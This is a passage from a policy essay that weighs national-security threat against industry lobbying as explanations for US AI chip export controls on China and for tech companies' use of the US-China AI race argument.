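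On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security followed with general rules that also covered chipmaking equipment. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justifies the rules by saying that China used such technology to produce weapons, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems. The bureau also wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The phrase came from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

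Domestic commercial interest explains the October 2022 export controls poorly. Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers lost customers. Specialised AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which might gain from weaker Chinese competitors, had little political influence before ChatGPT's release almost eight weeks later. But the government had not formally announced the August restrictions, so the affected companies had little time to campaign against them.

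The first US export rules restricted a chip only if it combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power, slowed the links, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US Bureau of Industry and Security thought these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

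In July 2023 the chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm planned a trip to Washington to try to prevent tighter export controls, Fortune (2023) reported. They asked officials to study the effects of the existing rules and pause before adding new ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023). The officials made no commitments. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from its test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls. The bureau (2023) cited uses in electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence.

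The 2023 decision is the strongest evidence in the sequence for the threat-driven explanation. The government made it even though three large companies had lobbied against it at the highest level.

The year's delay still mattered. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 rules. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that DeepSeek's success discredits the controls, because the company either managed without American chips or obtained them despite the ban. But that success may show only that the first rules left out chips that mattered.

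### The H20 and the 15 percent payment

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. The chip is weak for training models but good for running them. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it to China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and orders. On 14 July it said officials had promised to grant the licences.

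Personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, changed the president's mind, according to Phenomenal World. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if China did without them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the chips' release to a trade deal over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need and China mostly supplies.

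The H20 did not change between April and July, and China did not become less capable, so the danger the administration had cited does not easily explain the release. Nvidia's lobbying, the rare earths, or both could explain it.

In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. It is hard to see a security reason for the payment, since it does nothing to stop the H20 from strengthening the Chinese military if the chip would do so. If the chip is harmless, there was no security reason to restrict it or to charge for its sale. The payment did give the government a financial interest in further sales.

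Few sales followed. Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. Nvidia's H20 revenue for the quarter to October 2025 was about $50 million.

### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's peak processing speed is more than six times the H20's. Less than five months earlier, officials had defended releasing the H20 partly by saying it was weak. Blackwell was Nvidia's best generation on sale at both times.

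The formal rule came in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Exports could not reduce supply to American customers, and China could receive no more than half the number of chips shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The U.S. government would collect a 25 percent tariff.

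Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, Nvidia had to import the chips into the US from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, and pay the tariff before sending them on to China. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, this route made Chinese officials worry that the chips would arrive with hidden vulnerabilities.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Officials appear to have privately concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

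Huang had lobbied for months. Nvidia also led a campaign, with White House support, against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress dropped the act from the annual defence bill that December.

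The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* mentions a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards a White House ballroom. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, says the gift came months before the H200 approval. This timing is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it, and many companies gave money for the ballroom.

Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. This is evidence for the threat explanation, because a government guided only by Nvidia's commercial interest would have allowed sales of its most valuable product too.

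The approvals are harder to reconcile with the military reason. In May 2026, news reports said the Commerce Department had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In June, the Pentagon accused Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, Fortune reported.

### How many chips reached China

The ten companies' allowances totalled 750,000 chips. In July 2026 a US official called H200 exports "minimal", and in August Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero. Sales then picked up. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, or about 2 percent of its revenue.

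Beijing was the main obstacle to the sales. It had told companies to hold back on purchases in the spring and later withheld approval for large imports. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. That was roughly 13 percent of what Washington would have let each company buy. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators had earlier considered requiring companies to buy domestic chips in order to import American ones.

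Low shipments are therefore weak evidence of American caution, because Washington had authorised a large transfer of compute and a foreign government stopped most of it. The licences are better evidence of American motives than the deliveries are.

### The tightening of late 2026

On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against a common workaround, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres. It requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

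The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, and the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, was slow to restrict exports, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

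American policy on AI chip sales to China has shifted between security and commercial aims. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing their military uses. Nvidia then designed less powerful chips for the Chinese market, and Washington tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It said in July that it would grant licences, after Nvidia had lobbied for access to the market, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

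On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions and scrutiny in Washington could each explain the decision.

Congress also moved. On 3 December the last of the responsible committee leaders agreed to attach three export bills to the defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
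- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, including tools from allied countries.

Lawmakers had put the measures into the defence bill in July, months before the scandal, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the White House in September to remove or soften them, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). But the Gain AI Act had also reached the Senate's defence bill in 2025, and negotiators dropped it at the last stage. The 2026 measures survived that stage against opposition from a weakened Nvidia.

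The scandal both raised the perceived danger and weakened Nvidia's lobby, so the tightening doesn't clearly favour either threat or commercial interest as the explanation. Huang's testimony gave legislators new evidence of smuggling, but American officials had prosecuted chip smugglers before. If the danger alone had mattered, those prosecutions should have led to a tracking law sooner.

The new measures would also cost Nvidia less than they appear to. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China for now, and he told Fox News that sales might begin in two or three years, which is longer than the ban's minimum term. Negotiators softened the Match Act for toolmakers, who would need permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue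 to come from China, while Nvidia has told investors to expect none. The concession went to the industry that still had Chinese revenue to lose, as the interest-driven explanation predicts.

The remote-access rule affects more money. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could remove $44–62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no loss of total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the government could restrict Chinese demand in 2026 at little immediate cost to the country's most valuable company. The government had to be more willing to hurt the industry when it made the refusals of 2022 and 2023.

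### Does selling chips slow Huawei?

Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI czar at the time of the H20 and H200 decisions, defended the sales on security grounds. They argued that Chinese companies unable to buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Those orders pay for Huawei's research, and programmers learn to write for its chips instead of Nvidia's, so Huawei improves faster and may eventually compete abroad. Selling China older American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, while American companies kept the best chips.

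The argument works only if American chips replace Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of compute a year and domestic chipmakers can produce 40. Under a complete ban, China gets 40. If Washington allows sales of 50, China gets 90, and Huawei and its domestic competitors still sell all 40 units they can make. Imports reduce those sales only above 60 units, when the shortage has ended and China's compute has risen from 40 to 100.

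Nvidia could reply that dependence comes partly from software. Programmers who keep using Nvidia's tools have less reason to learn Huawei's, even when Huawei sells every chip it makes. This effect is plausible but slow, while the extra compute is available as soon as a data centre installs the chips.

Beijing's behaviour supports the first half of the argument. Its officials restricted imports to help domestic chipmakers, so they apparently believed that Nvidia's sales would hurt those companies. But the restrictions also defeat the policy, because China can limit its dependence on American chips whatever Washington permits. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 to become independent in semiconductors.

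The best evidence that keeping China dependent on American chips was a real reason for the sales would be an intelligence assessment, written before Huang's lobbying, that estimated how many sales Huawei would lose. Officials acting on such an assessment would keep the price of American chips low, deny China the tools to make its own, and reconsider the policy once Beijing blocked the imports. The argument would look like a pretext if officials had approved the sales before finding a security reason, or if they had known that Huawei was selling every chip it could make.

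No such assessment is public, and the terms of the H200 sales don't fit the argument well. A 25 percent tariff makes Nvidia's chips more expensive or less profitable to sell, and either effect helps Huawei. Requiring the chips to pass through the United States gave Beijing another reason to distrust them. Withholding Blackwell does fit the argument, since the aim was to sell older chips and keep the lead.

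Nvidia's conduct is mixed. Huang has warned since at least 2023 that controls would harm American leadership, and he repeated the point about Huawei under questioning in December 2026, when doing so was unlikely to win him support in Congress. That suggests he believes it. But the day before, Nvidia had signalled openness to export limits, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The company's trouble in Washington, rather than anything new about Huawei, explains the change.

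### Who gains from denying the chips

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly argued for strict export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the controls could determine whether China matched the United States in powerful AI. He expected such systems within a few years and thought building them would take millions of chips. If he is right about the timing, withholding chips now matters more than Huawei's progress over the next decade. People who expect AI to advance slowly have more reason to worry about Huawei, so the dispute depends partly on how soon each side expects powerful AI.

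The controls also help Anthropic commercially when they leave DeepSeek and its other Chinese competitors short of chips. The Gain AI Act would have made it easier for American buyers to get scarce chips, and Amazon and Microsoft, both large buyers, supported it.

Anthropic's position also has commercial drawbacks. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also runs models on Nvidia's chips, so Anthropic has been arguing against the interests of an investor and supplier. It has also stopped selling Claude to companies under Chinese control, which it says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The sales ban may also have protected its business by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have commercial interests at stake, so their opposing positions are weak evidence about whether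 the threat is real.

People with less to gain have made the same case. Phenomenal World quotes a letter to Lutnick from security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration, who called the H20's release "a strategic misstep". They did not buy or sell chips, and some were criticising a president they had served. Specialists on China may gain influence when the government takes the threat seriously, but that interest is smaller and less direct than a share of the chip market.

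### Lobbying or a trade bargain

The one serious explanation for the 2025 loosening besides Nvidia's interest is that the administration may have offered chips to keep China from restricting rare earth exports. Lutnick linked the two in July 2025, and Trump's H200 announcement came about six weeks after he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Bargaining still affected chip policy in November 2026, when Trump said of the new restrictions that he did not want to insult China just before a visit. Trading chips for minerals would be a response to a foreign threat, but that threat would be China's control of rare earths rather than Chinese AI.

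Bargaining with China explains the approval of H20 sales better than the approval of H200 sales. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of its approval, so by December 2025 American negotiators had reason to doubt that Beijing valued chips much as a concession. Nvidia, however, wanted both approvals. A record of Chinese negotiators asking for the H200 would considerably strengthen the bargaining explanation.

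The refusals of 2022 and 2023 are evidence that threat drove the decisions, because they went against powerful companies that stood to lose money. The approvals of 2025 and 2026 are evidence of commercial interest, since nothing suggests that the danger from Chinese AI had fallen, but the rare earths make this less certain. Officials may also have sincerely accepted Huang's claim that selling was safer. In that case, Nvidia would have changed their view of the threat, and the approvals would still have depended on its commercial interest.

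## Lobbying with the race against China

Other American technology companies advised officials on what to fear from China before Nvidia did. In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, published a history of the practice, *When the Chips Are Down*, with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu covered much of the same history for general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

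Her account covers 2017 to spring 2026 and draws on congressional testimony, advertisements, companies' submissions to government, press reports and interviews with China specialists. Companies used the race argument to seek military contracts, to oppose regulation, and to argue both for and against chip export controls. They changed their requests from one administration to the next but kept the premise that America must beat China.

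The history provides weaker evidence of the argument's effect, because it does not compare requests that mentioned China with similar requests that did not. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which Liu lists among the institutions that shaped President Biden's China policy.

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so American companies did not invent the rivalry. Chinese policy documents have placed AI at the centre of "international competition" since that year, according to Business Standard's *How China using cheap AI will get the world hooked*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American officials who worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry mainly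 about China reaching it first.

### What companies asked for and what they got

| Date | Who pressed | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars of federal funding | No such funding; Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Freedom from strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition | No general federal privacy law, but a $5 billion fine in 2019 |
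| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, and others | Defeat of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Data centres, government purchases, relief from state laws and copyright limits | Much of it in the AI Action Plan, but nothing on copyright |
| 2025–26 | Political committees funded by AI companies and investors | Sympathetic legislators | More than $100 million raised by one committee; effect on laws unclear |
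| May 2026 | Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, reportedly | A halt to an order on testing models before release | A delay of less than two weeks and a shorter testing period |

Altman's request is the only known case in which people with access to secret evidence checked the claim. In 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker investigation relayed by Kanchwala (2026) in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The agencies found no evidence of the project, and one official concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. The officials did not provide the money, despite the alleged threat.

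Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders discussed a "countries plan" to start a bidding war among world powers, including China and Russia, according to a New Yorker account summarised in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund the company because holding back would be dangerous. If the report is right, OpenAI considered encouraging the kind of race it had warned officials about. OpenAI says it never took such a plan seriously. Former employees disagree, and the New Yorker reports that executives dropped it after staff talked of resigning.

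Zuckerberg testified after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His prepared notes also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, as Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Congress passed no general privacy law, but it had failed to pass one for years before anyone mentioned China, so the argument explains little of that failure. The Federal Trade Commission still sued in 2020 to break up the company. In 2025 a judge ruled for Facebook's parent, Meta, partly because he thought it competed with TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese.

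### SB 1047 and the AI Action Plan

SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he did not mention China but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

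The opponents of SB 1047 got the veto they wanted, but it is not clear that the race argument was the reason. They had also argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source developers, and Newsom had his own reasons to keep AI companies in California. If he had mainly been afraid of Chinese AI, he would have had much the same reason to veto SB 53, which he signed.

OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, President Trump's national AI strategy, offers a better test because it used the same argument to support different requests. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that every proposal invoked the country. The plan, published in July 2025, favoured faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and less federal money for states with burdensome AI laws. It did not address copyright, although Trump said at its launch that AI companies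 could not be expected to pay for everything their models learned from.

If beating China was the stated reason for every request, it cannot explain why only some succeeded. The successful requests mostly suited an administration that already wanted more construction and less regulation. Trump's January 2025 order commissioning the plan had set the goal of American "global AI dominance", and Abiri notes that Google quoted the phrase approvingly in its submission. Companies may have helped form the administration's beliefs before 2025, but these submissions mostly repeated what officials had already said.

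The request for relief from state laws later failed a direct vote. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes a trade group that called the moratorium "important in the race against China" and advertisements warning that China could get the upper hand. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators who feared China also faced pressure from governors, children's safety groups and musicians. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of the relief Congress had refused.

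### Money for the 2026 elections

In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs for state politics.

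Leading the Future's return on that money is hard to measure. It backs candidates of both parties, so the Democrats' victory in November 2026 does not show whether it succeeded. A high win rate among its candidates would not show this either, because popular candidates attract money when they are already likely to win. A fairer measure would compare the AI votes of members it supported with those of members from similar districts whom it did not support. A difference would show the effect of the money, but the race argument might still have been only a slogan in the advertisements.

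### The order postponed in May 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off an AI executive order a few hours before he was due to sign it. The draft would have set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government their most advanced models 14 to 90 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Officials wanted to find weaknesses that could affect banks and utilities. Their concern had grown after Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

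Trump said he postponed the order because the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). Semafor instead reported that the delay followed a push from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, according to Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies whose models the scheme could have delayed. *Trump rinvia il decreto sull'AI* (2026), a less reliable report from Blasting News, adds that many executives could not attend at such short notice, which would have spoiled the photo opportunity.

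By 2 June Trump had signed a new version, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). China's AI did not become less capable in those twelve days, so the threat from China explains neither the delay nor the signing. Concern about hazards explains why there was an order at all. More than 60 Trump supporters had written to ask for government review of models before release, and Mythos had alarmed the banks. Commercial pressure is a plausible reason for cutting the longest review from 90 days to 30, but nobody has published a record of what Musk, Zuckerberg or Sacks said to the president.

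### Fear as a reason to drop rules

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the underlying bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up safety rules because they believe the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs any risk the rules would remove. If each power does this because it fears the others, all end up with fewer safeguards and none gains a lasting lead.

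The bargain can be written as an inequality. Suppose a rule delays AI development by *m* months, each month of lead is worth *v* to national security, and the rule lowers the probability of a disaster costing *L* by *p*. Dropping the rule makes sense if

*mv* > *pL*

Abiri disputes every term. He thinks *m* is small or even negative, because clear rules spare companies uncertainty about legal liability. He thinks *v* is small because AI capabilities spread quickly, and cites a comparison in which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He thinks *pL* is large because careless development could help terrorists make biological weapons or produce systems that nobody can control.

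His point about *v* can also be argued in reverse. Someone who believes a small lead in AGI could decide the balance of power will conclude that each month matters more as the gap shrinks. The value of a month depends on what the leader can do with it, which the size of the gap does not determine.

How much a rule shortens the American lead also depends on the kind of rule. If the lead is six months, a 30-day review before release cuts it to five. The delay does not grow with each new model, because developers can train the next one while the government tests the last. A rule that slowed all research by 10 percent would set developers back 1.2 months in the first year and six months after five years. The race argument is much stronger against the second rule than the first, but politicians and lobbyists have used it against both.

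There is good evidence that American officials reason as Abiri says. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system do what its users intend.

The revocation of Biden's AI order fits Abiri's account less well because Trump had already promised it during his campaign. The order had required developers to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right. Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already planned, which is consistent with the interest-driven explanation.

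Fear of China has not always led to fewer rules. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, warned that falling behind China in AI would mean falling behind everywhere, yet he also wanted safeguards. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, argue that the United States, China and the European Union follow different strategies because their domestic institutions differ. If fear of losing alone determined policy, we would expect all three to have deregulated similarly.

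China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a general licensing requirement from an earlier draft but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence on Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its deliberations are secret. Transformer reports a small piece of evidence that the US and China influence each other. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when Washington published the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

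### Is the race a fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Abiri. In a 2025 essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of this narrative is in the West. The actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

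Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AGI could be extremely dangerous, and in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they take seriously the possibility that the first country to develop it could dominate the others. But they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build AI far beyond human ability, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into trying. Chinese planning documents contain much more about using AI in industry than about AGI.

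But "race" can also mean only that China is a capable competitor whose AI could strengthen its economy and armed forces. This weaker claim has much better support. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones, that state support had helped, and that China would probably remain at least a close second. It also notes that Chinese leaders want AI to improve their military capabilities, though they talk less about AGI than people in Washington do.

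The race argument gets much of its force from speakers switching between these two versions. A speaker can point out that China has good models and conclude that America must win a contest for permanent dominance, though China may not be competing for that. The weaker version is a reason to protect military secrets, test Chinese models and perhaps restrict chips, but it's a poor reason to skip safety tests on a chatbot.

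Rising Chinese capability also doesn't explain when Americans use the argument. Altman and Zuckerberg used it seven or eight years before R1. More recently, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models months behind American ones, yet commentators keep saying that China is catching up. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, Americans have a reason to hurry if their lead is small and to protect it if it is large, so no evidence about China could ever favour slowing down.

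### Believers and officials

Some people who make the race argument plainly believe it, as Liu concedes. NonZero Newsletter, which criticizes Silicon Valley's hostility to China, describes the views of Anthropic's Dario Amodei as more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. Outsiders cannot measure sincerity, but Amodei's support for export controls has done his company some harm, and Altman faced no comparable harm when he asked for funding in 2017.

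Sincere belief in the threat is also weaker evidence than it might seem that the threat sets the pace of spending, because a lobby's exaggerations can create that belief, as in Snyder's account of the Cold War.

Officials also saw China as a threat, which is a stronger objection to the idea that companies invented it. Generals and diplomats had been planning for a stronger China long before OpenAI existed. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior staff brought up China in every background conversation and calculated each move to keep it from getting ahead in AI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and concluded that the framing came largely from state actors and policy pundits who saw AI's military uses as central to national security.

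Even so, officials and companies are hard to separate completely. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of the military supplier Palantir. Transformer describes a similar overlap between Biden's advisers and research institutes with philanthropic funding. The foundation that provided the funding mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes, but it too had a view about what officials should fear.

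Companies that agree America must stay ahead still ask for different policies, and they tend to ask for what suits them. Anthropic and Nvidia made opposite requests on chip exports. Google's and Anthropic's 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan differed less. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic wanted fewer barriers to building and using AI, but also a government able to assess any powerful system quickly.

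The disagreement became sharpest in September 2026, when Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown in AI development and Altman supported the idea. Trump rejected it, citing the contest with China, and his allies dismissed the companies' worries as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Amodei himself had not abandoned the race argument. Qian quotes him as saying that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

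When the leading AI companies wanted to slow down, Trump used the race argument against them. If the argument were simply their tool, we would expect politicians to have used it less at that point. Trump may have believed it, or he may have been protecting other interests, since a slowdown would also hurt chipmakers, builders and the stock market. Either way, the argument no longer depended on the companies that had promoted it for years.

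### Why a profitable claim can still be true

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't by itself show whether the claim is false. Flood insurers, for example, profit from talk of floods, but houses near rivers do flood.

Officials should usually give less weight to a claim when its source would profit from it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has a secret AGI programme. A company that would profit from saying the programme exists says so 90 percent of the time if it does and 80 percent of the time if it does not. After hearing the company, the official should raise the estimate only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53 percent. An analyst with no stake might make the same claim 90 percent of the time when it is true but only 20 percent of the time when it is false, so hearing the analyst should raise the estimate from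 50 percent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent.

The company's claim is almost worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to lower the estimate of the danger. Claims that the race is a fiction should also count for little when they come from a company that wants to sell chips in China, since it has reason to play down the danger.

Repetition can mislead officials. If ten companies with the same interest each make a claim, an official learns little more than if only one had made it. An official who treats them as ten independent analysts will soon be nearly certain it is true. That may be how people in Washington came to treat as common knowledge a claim that intelligence agencies could not confirm in 2017.

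### From an argument to a budget

Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. The podcast Computer Says Maybe goes further, claiming that "beat China" effectively brings blank cheques from Congress. The Pentagon's unfunded $46 billion request for AI infrastructure is a counterexample, since officials cited China in support of it.

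Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, invoked China while urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and that both won large contracts. But Scale received its $249 million deal in 2022, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, warned a House subcommittee about China in 2023, so his testimony cannot have won the contract. Scale may have made the same case privately earlier. The "up to $10 billion" figure for Palantir's contract is only a ceiling.

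Lobbyists have had more visible success in blocking rules than in obtaining money, but blocking a bill is easier than passing one in the American system. Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce, and governors can veto a state bill on their own. An AI rule that fails after companies warn about China might well have failed anyway. New spending has to pass every stage of the legislative process, so a budget increase caused by the China argument would be better evidence of the argument's influence than a failed rule.

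To show that the argument changed a budget, a researcher would need the amount officials planned before they heard it, a different amount afterwards, and a record of why they changed their minds. It would also help to compare how lawmakers treated two similar research requests of equal merit when only one mentioned China. The two versions of the 2026 executive order come closest to such a record. The draft allowed reviews of up to 90 days and the signed text up to 30, but both concern a voluntary test that costs the government little. Emails and meeting notes from the twelve days between the two versions would show whether anyone linked the shorter limit to China.

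## Compute spending in China and Europe

The race argument assumes that China is racing too. If it is, Richardson's action-reaction model predicts that Chinese spending on compute will rise when American spending does. Europe is a useful contrast because its governments also buy compute, but they are not in a comparable race with China and have few companies that build leading AI models.

### How much Chinese companies spend

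Large American technology companies have several times the capital expenditure of large Chinese ones. Caixin Global (2026) reports estimates from the credit-rating agency Moody's, and Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* gives lower estimates from the investment firm Capital Group.

| Estimate | Chinese companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Group, 2025 | $57 billion | $425 billion |
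| Capital Group, 2026 | $118 billion | $791 billion |
| Moody's, 2025 | about $65 billion | no comparable figure |
| Moody's, 2026 | $140–165 billion | over $785 billion |

According to Capital Group's figures, Chinese spending doubled while American spending rose 86 percent. The United States went from spending 7.5 times as much as China to 6.7 times as much, but the gap in dollars grew from $368 billion to $673 billion. The increases in both countries are consistent with a race, but also with a worldwide boom in demand for AI.

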